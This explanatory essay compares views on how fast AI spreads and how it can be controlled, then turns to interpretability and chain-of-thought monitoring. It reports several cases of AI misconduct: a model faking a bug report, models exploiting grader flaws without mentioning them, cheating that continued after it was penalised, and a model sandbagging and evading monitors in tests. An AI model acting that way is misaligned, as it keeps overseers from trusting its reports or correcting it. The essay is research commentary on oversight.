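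On adoption, they point to evidence that many people use AI but don't use it much. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The guide adds that nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users turned to them on any given day.

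Diffusion can be slower still. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. In most of them, institutions still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because a complicated model is harder to test for every situation that may arise. Collective decisions add further delay. American air traffic controllers still work with mid-twentieth-century technology, even though everyone can see its drawbacks.

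### Electric motors in factories

The essay's main historical example is the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David, whose work the essay relies on, nearly 40 years passed before the benefits showed up in productivity statistics.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long shaft near the ceiling, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to each machine. Owners who switched to electricity often replaced the engine with a large motor, kept the shafts and belts, and gained little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Machines no longer had to stand near a shaft, so managers could arrange them in the order of the work. This required new buildings, new ways of supervising production, and workers who could act more independently, whom firms had to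 recruit and train differently. Each industry had to experiment to find out what worked.

The case shows that a superior technology can be on sale for decades before it becomes profitable to use, but it is weaker evidence about how long AI will take. Some of the delay occurred because owners were reluctant to scrap usable factories, and office software can be replaced much faster than a factory. AI may also help plan the changes that its own use requires, which an electric motor could not do.

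A technology whose benefits arrive slowly can still do harm quickly. Leaded petrol spread quickly because a motorist only had to fill the tank. A chatbot is similar, since anyone with a phone can start using it today, while an AI system that runs a hospital's admissions is more like the electric motor, which spread slowly.

### Races between firms and between countries

Even if AI spreads slowly, competition might push firms to use it carelessly. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such races to the bottom have happened before and that governments know how to end them.

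Suppose a guard on a machine costs a factory $1 million a year and prevents injuries that would cost its workers $3 million. If the workers bear that cost, factories without guards can undercut those with them, and careful owners either remove their guards or go out of business. If the law makes the factory pay for injuries, leaving off the guard costs it a net $2 million a year, so even owners who care only about profit will install one, and the race to cut safety stops. The essay describes similar races in American clothing factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mines and early aviation. Governments ended them by inspecting firms, making them liable for harm and requiring labels that let buyers recognise safe products.

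The essay's example from AI is self-driving cars. Waymo, the most cautious of four leading companies, became the most successful. Cruise and Uber were less careful. Cruise lost its operating licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla, which critics accuse of testing its software on its customers, faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. The essay argues that safety contributed to commercial success. Four companies are a small sample, though, and Waymo's parent, Alphabet, which also owns Google, had enough money to fund years of cautious development.

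They admit that social media went differently. The companies competed to make their recommendation software more absorbing, and regulators were slow to act. A car crash has an obvious cause and embarrasses the manufacturer the same day, but it is hard to show that a feed made a particular teenager depressed. The same difficulty protected the makers of leaded petrol for decades. The remedy therefore works only where someone can trace the harm to a firm, and these researchers expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media.

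Countries might race as well. Narayanan and Kapoor think that, for accidents, nuclear power is a better comparison for AI than the more common one, nuclear weapons. A government that neglects the safety of its power stations mostly endangers its own citizens and gains no advantage over a rival. The great powers never raced to build unsafe reactors the way they raced to build nuclear weapons. In many countries, fear of accidents produced a backlash that held nuclear power back. The comparison depends on accidents staying local, which was only partly true of Chernobyl, whose fallout spread across Europe. It may be less true of AI agents that work over the internet, where a fault in one country can damage computers in another.

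The essay leaves out military AI because governments keep much of it secret and its competitive pressures differ. It acknowledges that military AI is a serious concern and that the comparison with weapons may fit it. Readers who cite the essay as a general answer to fears about AI often miss this exclusion. In military use, one side intends to harm the other, so there is nobody to hold the careless party responsible for the harm, which is how the other races were stopped.

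### Means of control

Public discussion of AI safety tends to concentrate on two ways to control a system: training it so well that people can leave safety decisions to it, and having a person approve every action. Narayanan and Kapoor think both have a limited role. They regard the training as easy to get around. Constant approval removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer ends up approving everything without reading it or the firm loses to a competitor that has dropped the reviews.

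They recommend methods that lie between the two, most of them borrowed from other branches of engineering. Consider an AI agent that pays a company's bills:

- **Least privilege.** The agent has access only to what the job requires. It can pay suppliers on a list but cannot add anyone to the list.
- **Monitoring.** Other software watches the payments as they happen and alerts a person to any that look unusual.
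- **Circuit breakers.** All payments stop once the day's total passes a set amount. Stock exchanges adopted new measures of this kind after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.
- **Fail-safes.** If the agent malfunctions, the system holds every bill until a clerk has looked at it.
- **Audits.** Before the launch and at intervals afterwards, accountants test the agent on sample bills, including forged ones.
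- **Reversible actions.** The bank delays each payment by a day, so that staff can still cancel it.

The essay also mentions *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that code meets its specification, and the use of simple, reliable AI systems to supervise more capable ones. It predicts that this kind of work will take up a growing share of people's jobs, much as factory workers moved from making things by hand to running the machines that make them. It also predicts that market forces will drive most of the change, because a badly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be worth buying.

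None of these methods requires anyone to understand how the agent reaches its decisions, so they partly answer the worry about opacity. But someone has to know in advance what an unusual payment looks like and how large a total is too large. That is easy with bills and much harder with a research programme or an economic policy. The argument also depends on another of the paper's claims, that AI systems will not become much more capable than people who have AI help.

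The AI Futures Project accepts these controls as a way to gain time while AI is roughly as capable as people are, but doubts that they will work after that. It compares the problem to espionage. Even an intelligence agency with excellent computer security must worry that some of its staff are working for the enemy.

### The boldest adopters

The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor drew their conclusions about how fast AI spreads from the wrong adopters. Their examples, courts and hospitals, are among the most cautious institutions, and the group expects the most aggressive adopters to set the pace.

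The group's explanation is that general-purpose chatbots fit into existing work much as an assistant would, so people adopt them without waiting for their institutions, and sometimes against the rules. When a hospital buys a tool that predicts which patients will fall ill, its directors hold meetings, pay the supplier, hire specialists to connect the tool to their records and send the doctors for training. But a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT without anyone's permission. The group cites one study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

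Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that such figures don't show what people do with the software. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but that included having it type up dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The figures of 12 and 76 per cent are too far apart to measure the same behaviour, and neither shows how often doctors followed the advice. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider asking for a second opinion a sensible use, since even an unreliable system can catch mistakes.

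The AI Futures Project gives more weight to its claim that adoption by most of the economy hardly matters. It expects the decisive adopters to be AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories come first because their use of AI to do AI research could set off the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described. They face little regulation, and their staff know the product better than anyone. The group also cites a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It notes that in 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four leading developers, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The group had not expected a step of that kind until late 2026.

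Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement would not get around the obstacles that matter, because those obstacles lie outside the AI system. They also expect machines to take over AI research gradually. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump but points out that a smooth curve can still be very steep.

### Adoption in 2026

The best official evidence on firms' use of AI comes from a survey that asks a representative sample of American businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used it. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17 and 20 per cent said yes from December 2025 to May 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts the same survey, puts the share at 17.3 per cent in early November 2025 and 24.6 per cent around the start of October 2026. Earlier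 figures are much lower, but the difference can't be read as growth because until November 2025 the survey asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about any business function.

An increase of two-fifths in eleven months is fast compared with the spread of electric motors. If growth continued in a straight line, half of American firms would use AI by late 2029, seven years after ChatGPT appeared. But new technologies seldom spread that way, and a firm that has used AI in the past two weeks may not use it widely. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper based on the same survey, found that 57 per cent of the firms using AI at the turn of the year used it in three or fewer business functions.

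Other ways of counting give much higher figures:

- **Large firms.** The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged six rounds of the survey up to October and got 40.7 per cent for firms with at least 250 employees.
- **Workers.** Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41 per cent of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025, when only 18 per cent of firms said they used AI.
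- **Everyone.** The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts use at work or at home at 62 per cent of Americans in May 2026.
- **Paying customers.** More than half of businesses paid for an AI product by September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). That is twice the share that told the Census Bureau they used AI, so the two sources must be looking at different businesses. The higher figure appears to rest on data from Ramp, a company that issues payment cards to firms, whose customers are probably keener on new software than most.

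The gap between workers and firms exists partly because large firms employ more people and use AI more. It also fits the AI Futures Project's account of employees who don't wait for their employers.

The official figures cast doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. By October, 27.6 per cent of businesses in health care and social assistance used AI, more than the national average. In May the share was 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance and only about 14 per cent in retail. A defender could answer that the claim is about dangerous tasks, and that a clinic may use AI only to write letters. The survey data are not enough to settle this, but heavy regulation of a sector evidently does not keep AI out.

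The evidence on profits favours the normal-technology view. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent were using agents at scale, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, while the share among smaller companies stayed at 22 per cent. Eight in ten respondents who used AI at work said it made them more productive. Yet only 37 per cent credited AI with any contribution to their company's operating profit, about the same as the year before. The share of respondents who reported job cuts in 2026 was also only about half the share who had predicted them in 2025.

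This looks much like the early electric factory. About 6 per cent of respondents worked for companies that attributed at least 5 per cent of their profit to AI and called its effect significant. Those companies had redesigned their work around AI, while others had added it to existing routines. McKinsey's sample is far from typical, however. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations used AI regularly, several times the official figure, and McKinsey sells advice on how to adopt it. Enthusiasts would probably exaggerate their profits from AI, which makes the flat 37 per cent more believable.

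Smaller companies show the same gap between trying AI and relying on it. In a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 business owners who had been through its training programme, 86 per cent used AI and 15 per cent had fully built it into their main operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

ChatGPT's growth is the best evidence against expecting AI to follow the same course. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than they adopted most technologies in history. Narayanan and Kapoor object to a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, because it counts only curious early users. They note that reaching 200 million took another year. But growth later sped up, and in October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the number of weekly users at 800 million, about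 a tenth of the world's population. That figure includes people who ask ChatGPT for one recipe a week, so it shows how widely AI has spread but very little about how much work it does.

The AI Futures Project expects speed to matter most in software development at the AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's products and systems in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Google's chief executive put AI's share of the company's new code at more than a quarter in October 2024 and well above 30 per cent the following April. These figures come from the companies themselves, which sell AI. Writing code is also only part of research. If programmers still decide what to build and check the results, a tool that writes four-fifths of the code may speed up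 the whole project by much less than fivefold. Even so, the change at Anthropic took little over a year, which is far shorter than a 40-year delay.

Both sides can therefore cite evidence from 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor have been broadly right so far about the average firm, which determines what happens to employment and growth. The AI Futures Project has been right that a few organisations move much faster, and its forecast depends on those few. A survey of American businesses could keep showing modest figures for years while AI laboratories automated their own research, so it cannot refute that forecast.

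### Attackers and slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor do not apply their argument from slow diffusion to the misuse of AI. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their account of jobs and growth but thought the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons justified extraordinary government action. They replied in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, that slow diffusion is their argument about the labour market. Misuse, they wrote, depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and attackers do not have to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt technology.

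Every limit in the essay's account of innovation and diffusion assumes a user who must answer for mistakes. But a criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers needs no training programme, regulatory approval or agreement with a trade union. He can try again if the attack fails nine times in ten, whereas a hospital could never buy software that failed so often.

These researchers expect defenders to cope with attackers who use AI, and they cite a precedent. For years, programmers have had free tools that search software for weaknesses on a scale no person could match. Attackers could use them too, but defenders gained more, because they had better access to their own systems and could repair what they found. The researchers admit that earlier changes of this sort were rough. When malicious programs first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping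 sites. The researchers also expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies at real risk.

Slow diffusion makes that risk worse. The obstacles that keep a hospital from suddenly replacing its staff also delay its purchase of better defences, but they don't delay attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor propose that governments pay for stronger defences in places that cannot afford their own, though they describe the US government's efforts so far as underwhelming.

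## How far can people inspect an AI system's reasoning?

People who can't judge an AI system's decision on its merits might still be able to judge how the system reached it. Researchers can either study the activity inside the network, a field known as *interpretability*, or read the *chain of thought*, the working that many models write out before they answer.

### Why the weights explain nothing

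Anyone who downloads an openly released model can look up every weight in it, but no weight has a meaning by itself, as a small calculation shows. Take a unit that multiplies its input x by a weight w₁, replaces any negative result with zero, and sends the result on through a second weight w₂:

output = w₂ × max(0, w₁ × x)

If a network multiplies its input by two weights, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 4, an input of 2 produces 24. If w₁ is changed to 6 and w₂ to 2, the output is still 24, and the two versions agree for every other input as well. The network's behaviour depends only on the product of the two weights. In a large model, each weight combines with a great many others.

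### Secrecy, lack of training and scale

Jenna Burrell, a sociologist of technology, distinguished three sources of opacity in *How the machine "thinks"* (2016). A company or government may keep an algorithm secret. The people it affects may lack the training to read code, which Virginia Tech's *Reading Group Summary* (2019) describes as a specialised skill. Or a machine-learning algorithm may work at a scale and in a way that doesn't fit human reasoning. Burrell illustrated this third source with a small network that reads handwritten digits. A person might look for a loop or a horizontal bar, but the network's units did not divide up the task that way.

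Secrecy and lack of training kept people from inspecting technology long before machine learning, and both have familiar remedies. A court can order a firm to disclose its methods, and a person who can't read code can hire someone who can. Volkswagen hid software in its diesel cars that reduced emissions only during official tests, but once investigators had the code, they could work out what it did. Neither remedy helps when a system is too large to follow, because the firm's own engineers can't follow it either.

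The philosopher Paul Humphreys had already described something similar in computer simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). He calls a process *essentially epistemically opaque* to someone whose nature makes it impossible for them to know everything in the process that bears on whether to believe its result. A weather forecast is opaque in this sense because nobody could follow the billions of calculations behind it. Meteorologists can still explain much about their models, because people wrote the equations and each variable stands for something, such as air pressure.

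So essential opacity is not particular to machine learning, though machine learning adds systems whose parts nobody gave a meaning. Humphreys's definition also counts a process as essentially opaque if people cannot know *all* that is relevant to it, but mechanics find faults in aircraft engines even though nobody knows everything relevant about them. *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* points out that his definitions allow a process to be more or less opaque, and interpretability researchers are in effect trying to make networks less so.

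### Finding features and tracing how they combine

In most networks, a single unit responds to several unrelated things, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has units and spreads each concept over many units. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a way around this problem and apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. In one example, the model completes the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

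The researchers began by looking for *features*, patterns of activity that correspond to something a person can name. They trained a second network to reproduce the model's activity using 30 million components, only a few of which are active at any moment. To find out what a component represented, they collected the passages that activated it most strongly and looked for what they had in common. One group of components was active on text about Texas.

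The researchers then calculated how much each active feature strengthened or weakened the others on this one phrase, discarded the weak links and drew a diagram of the rest. In the diagram, the Dallas features strengthened the Texas features. The Texas features and the features for "capital" strengthened the features that promote the answer "Austin". The diagram also included a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

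The diagram describes the second network, which only approximates the original model, so the researchers tested the diagram by altering activity in the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This test matters most because a plausible diagram could be wrong, and a person who looks at enough features will find some that seem to explain the answer.

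### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers along separate paths, rather than adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens as people learn to do at school. Features on one path estimate the sum, which for 36 + 59 they put near 92. Features on another path deal only with the last digits. They act like an entry in a memorised table, giving a last digit of 5 for any pair of numbers that end in 6 and 9. The model answers 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

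The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced its activity on this longer exchange too and found the same features as before, with no sign of carrying. The model probably learned to add through one part of its training and to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, so nothing made its explanation match its method.

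The same table entry was also active in text unrelated to school arithmetic. In a list of scientific references, for example, it helped the model predict the year in which a journal published its 36th volume. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the answer is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if their account is right. Few people would have thought to look for addition there, and questioning the model would not have revealed it.

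### Concepts that never reach the page

Training a second network with millions of components is expensive, and somebody has to interpret each component. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a cheaper method, the *Jacobian lens*. It shows which words the activity in the middle of a network disposes the model to produce, whether or not it goes on to produce them. For each layer of the network, the researchers calculate

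J = average of (change in last-layer activity ÷ small change in this layer's activity)

word scores = W × (J × this layer's activity, rescaled)

J is a large table of numbers that records how a small change in this layer typically carries through to the end, at the current word and at later ones. W is the model's own last step, which turns activity into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The researchers averaged these effects over 1,000 passages to separate a general disposition to produce a word from the activity's effect in one particular sentence. The highest-scoring words are the readout.

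The model completes the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in the readout of the middle layers, though it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. To check whether the pattern for "spider" simply contains some of the pattern for "8", the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the hidden concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers.

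Another experiment showed that the lens misses some of what the model uses. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Its knowledge of the language evidently existed in some other form that the swap didn't change. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model uses the patterns they can read for deliberate, flexible reasoning, but not for routine processing.

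The lens has already revealed things that would interest an inspector, including signs that a model recognises it is being tested. In one case, when Anthropic was checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model failed to find a bug in some code, so it added one and claimed to have found it. The word "fake" appeared in the lens's readout as the model wrote that it would "add" something, before its text contained any hint of deception.

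Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that every harmful plan would show up in this way. Training might reinforce a bad habit until it became routine, and the lens misses routine processing. The lens can identify only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary. It shows which concepts are present but not how they relate, so a readout with "user", "deceive" and "refuse" could come from a model that is deceiving a user or one that is refusing to. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise.

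Anthropic invited outside experts to comment and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of the experts, Neel Nanda, leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind. His team reproduced the central findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly released model from another company, so the findings are unlikely to be peculiar to Claude. He expects the lens to give investigators useful leads but also many false alarms, and would not be surprised if it were no help in a given investigation.

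### How often models mention a hint

People can read a chain of thought without such instruments, since it is mostly ordinary prose. Developers have models write one because they found that models solve hard problems better when they write out intermediate steps. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the patterns that their lens detects, Sonnet 4.5 did much worse at mathematical problems it had to answer at once. Its performance fell far less when it could write out its steps, because the written text substituted for the internal workspace.

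A model's written reasoning may still not be *faithful*, meaning that it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. One way to test this is to alter the text. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study in which researchers cut Claude's reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If the answer stays the same after all these changes, the model was probably not relying on the text.

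In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average, it did in 25 per cent of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1. For hints stating that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, which an overseer would particularly want to know about, the figures were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1.

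The researchers also trained models in settings where they could earn full marks by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The models learned to use the flaw on more than 99 per cent of problems. In five of the six settings, they mentioned it on fewer than 2 per cent of problems.

These poor rates were measured with hints such as "the professor favours A", which a model can use without any working and so has no need to write about. *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"* (2025), a report by METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, describes similar experiments with hints that a model could exploit only by doing a difficult calculation. The models then almost always wrote the calculation out. A chain of thought is therefore a better guide to long plans than to quick biases. It is likely to reveal elaborate sabotage, as long as models cannot plan it without writing, but it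 may well not show that a loan decision depended on the applicant's name.

*Lie to Me* distinguishes faithfulness from *monitorability*, which is how well an overseer can detect problems from the model's written reasoning. A model could write only true things about its reasoning and still leave out the one fact the overseer needed.

### Why the text may become harder to read

In July 2025 Tomek Korbak and some 40 colleagues from AI companies, universities and institutes published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which calls the chain of thought a "fragile" opportunity to monitor a model's reasoning. A language model of the usual design passes each word fragment through a fixed number of layers, so it has to write out any reasoning too long for one pass, and people can read that text. Korbak and colleagues described several ways people might lose the ability to follow a model's reasoning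 like this.

Developers increasingly train models on whether the final answer is right. This training doesn't reward legible reasoning, so the chain of thought might drift towards a private shorthand. Developers might also train the chain of thought itself to look good. In an experiment reported in March 2025, OpenAI penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat on programming tasks. With enough training, the model stopped writing about cheating but continued to do it. Even without a direct penalty, training a model to give pleasant answers may also affect how it writes its reasoning. Engineers might also build models that do long reasoning internally and write less of it down.

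Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of Korbak's co-authors (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*). On 3 September 2026, 14 months after Korbak's paper, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported in its *Safety overview* that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating.

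OpenAI tested whether Astra could avoid detection when instructed to. Astra could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that the evidence of evasion came largely from such instructed tests. The company found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text, and concluded that the risk may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This conclusion agrees with METR's findings on easy and difficult hints.

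Astra's monitorability fell in OpenAI's standard evaluations as well as in tests that push the model to evade its monitors. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's description of the decrease in standard evaluations from the technical report on the model. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the technical report calls the decrease substantial.

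OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct. But if those flags depended partly on the chain of thought, a model that writes down less would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better. OpenAI itself concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

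Astra's design is a further step in the direction that Korbak and colleagues feared. Fortune (2026) reported that it uses *looped Transformers*, in which activity passes through the same layers more than once before the model writes anything, so more reasoning can take place between one written word and the next. Several safety experts told the magazine that Astra's own reasoning alarmed them less than the precedent, since competitors may copy the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on a common industry standard. Without one, firms that accept weaker performance to keep their models readable could lose out in a race to the bottom. Regulators might find this race harder to stop than the one over factory safety, because no accident would be as easy to trace to unreadable reasoning as a severed finger is to a machine without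 a guard.

### How much anyone has explained

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to be able to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, much as a brain scan reveals disease. He thought models equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for humanity not to understand how such systems work.

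Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied the following month in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the project was probably hopeless. They argued that a model's behaviour depends on so many interacting parts that no explanation short enough for a person to grasp could capture it. They preferred to study broad patterns across a whole network, as meteorologists study storms without tracking molecules. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which regards advanced AI as a possible cause of human extinction, so not everyone who doubts interpretability thinks AI is a normal technology.

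Researchers in the field have also had disappointments. In March 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders, a tool closely related to the one Lindsey and colleagues used, did worse than a much simpler statistical method at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team gave the tool a lower priority. But this result concerned one task, and a tool that is poor at detecting a known problem can still help people discover one they had not thought of.

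Nobody has measured what share of a large model's behaviour people can explain, and researchers would first have to agree on how to count behaviours. The available figures cover narrower things:

- **Features found.** Amodei wrote that researchers had found some 30 million features in one of Anthropic's models, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.
- **Fidelity of the substitute.** *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on method, tested the more interpretable network in place of a small research model. It predicted the same next word about half the time.
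- **Prompts explained.** Lindsey and colleagues judged that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then covered only a small fraction of what went on in the model.
- **Activity read.** The patterns that the Jacobian lens picks out never account for more than 10 per cent of the variation in a layer's activity.

How much of a model's behaviour the lens explains depends on the task, so the last figure does not mean that it explains 10 per cent. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They split the activity for each concept into the small part that the lens can read and the much larger remainder. When they swapped only the readable part for another concept's, the substitute became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, against 5 per cent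 when they swapped the remainder. The readable part matters a great deal for what a model reports about itself, but Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the research that it matters very little for fluent writing and simple recall.

These numbers are well below what a scan would need to reliably detect most problems, and Nanda, who thinks highly of the new lens, says that basically no existing technique is reliable in a given investigation. But the figures don't support Hendrycks and Hiscott's stronger claim either. Researchers predicted the effects of changing a model's internal activity, then made the changes and were often right, which would hardly be possible if networks were completely incomprehensible.

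Partial methods can also find faults. In early 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the software that graded its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that succeeded had the weights and the training data, and some of them used interpretability tools. The team that failed could only converse with the model. When Gurnee and colleagues later applied their lens to a model with the same kind of fault, the words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the readout. But all four teams knew there was a fault to find. Someone who inspects a commercial model does not know whether there is one, and a search that finds nothing may have missed a fault in the part of the model that nobody can yet read.

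## Have people safely used tools they did not understand?

People have less need to understand a system if they can judge it by its results, as doctors have long judged drugs. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors prescribed it for some 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and fever. The psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium calmed manic patients. Doctors still use it to stabilise mood, though researchers are unsure how it works.

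### Trials in place of explanations

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used such cases to defend opaque AI in medicine:

1. An explanation is good evidence for a decision only where people know the relevant causes well. Structural engineers usually do, so they can explain why a bridge will stand.
2. Medicine's knowledge of causes is patchy, and its plausible explanations are often wrong.
3. A careful trial can show that a treatment works even if nobody knows why.
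4. Doctors should therefore judge an AI system by its measured accuracy, and should not choose a less accurate one because they can follow it.

Breast cancer surgery illustrates the second step. For a long time, surgeons removed the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue, on the theory that taking more would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. London also notes that about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although most have a theory behind them.

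London would have regulators approve each system for particular tasks, as they approve a drug for particular illnesses, after trials that compare it with ordinary care. He does not think a good score is enough reason for hospitals to trust a program, and he would have them keep checking its accuracy after approval. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which argues that physicians should avoid straightforward uses of opaque AI, treats London's point as the best objection to its own position.

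Measured accuracy can hide a dangerous mistake. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The model was right about the records, because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. Testing the model on more old records would only have confirmed its rule, whereas a doctor who could read the rule would have spotted the problem. London replies that the model predicted something other than what the hospital needed to know, and that a trial of the actual use would have shown this. He is probably right, but somebody has to suspect a problem before running the right trial, and reading the model is one way to find it.

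Aspirin's history also shows how long a rare harm can escape notice. Around 1980, about 80 years after aspirin went on sale, American researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Doctors and parents stopped giving it to such children, and reported American cases fell from 555 in 1980 to no more than 36 a year after 1986. The researchers found the link by comparing sick children with healthy ones, without knowing the mechanism, which supports London's method. But the method took decades to reveal the harm, and it required that most of the population be unaffected.

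A trial of an AI system also differs from a drug trial in what it tests. Every lithium tablet holds the same substance, so a trial with 1,000 patients tests one treatment 1,000 times. An AI system that recommends treatments may give those patients hundreds of different recommendations, and the trial may include only a few cases of any one kind.

### People are opaque too

Patients already trust doctors, who cannot list everything that went into a diagnosis. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They gave reasons such as the knit or the weave, and nobody mentioned position. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 was similarly unreliable. The argument is that society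 can cope with opaque machines if it can rely on the judgement of people who don't know the reasons for their own choices.

The usual reply is that people know one another in a way that they do not know AI systems. They share a psychology and have thousands of years of experience with each other's faults. They know that a surgeon who has been awake all night makes more mistakes, and that a witness may lie to protect a brother. A person who can explain a contract in detail can nearly always count its pages. Language models do not reliably follow this pattern, and some have solved difficult mathematical problems while miscounting the letters in a word.

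This reply is strongest for unfamiliar situations, where people predict each other by imagining what they would do themselves. It is weaker where institutions never relied on sympathy. A bank requires two signatures on a large payment because it can't read its employees' minds, and the same rule works for software. But two copies of one AI model can easily make the same odd mistake on the same day, which two employees seldom do.

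### Three Mile Island

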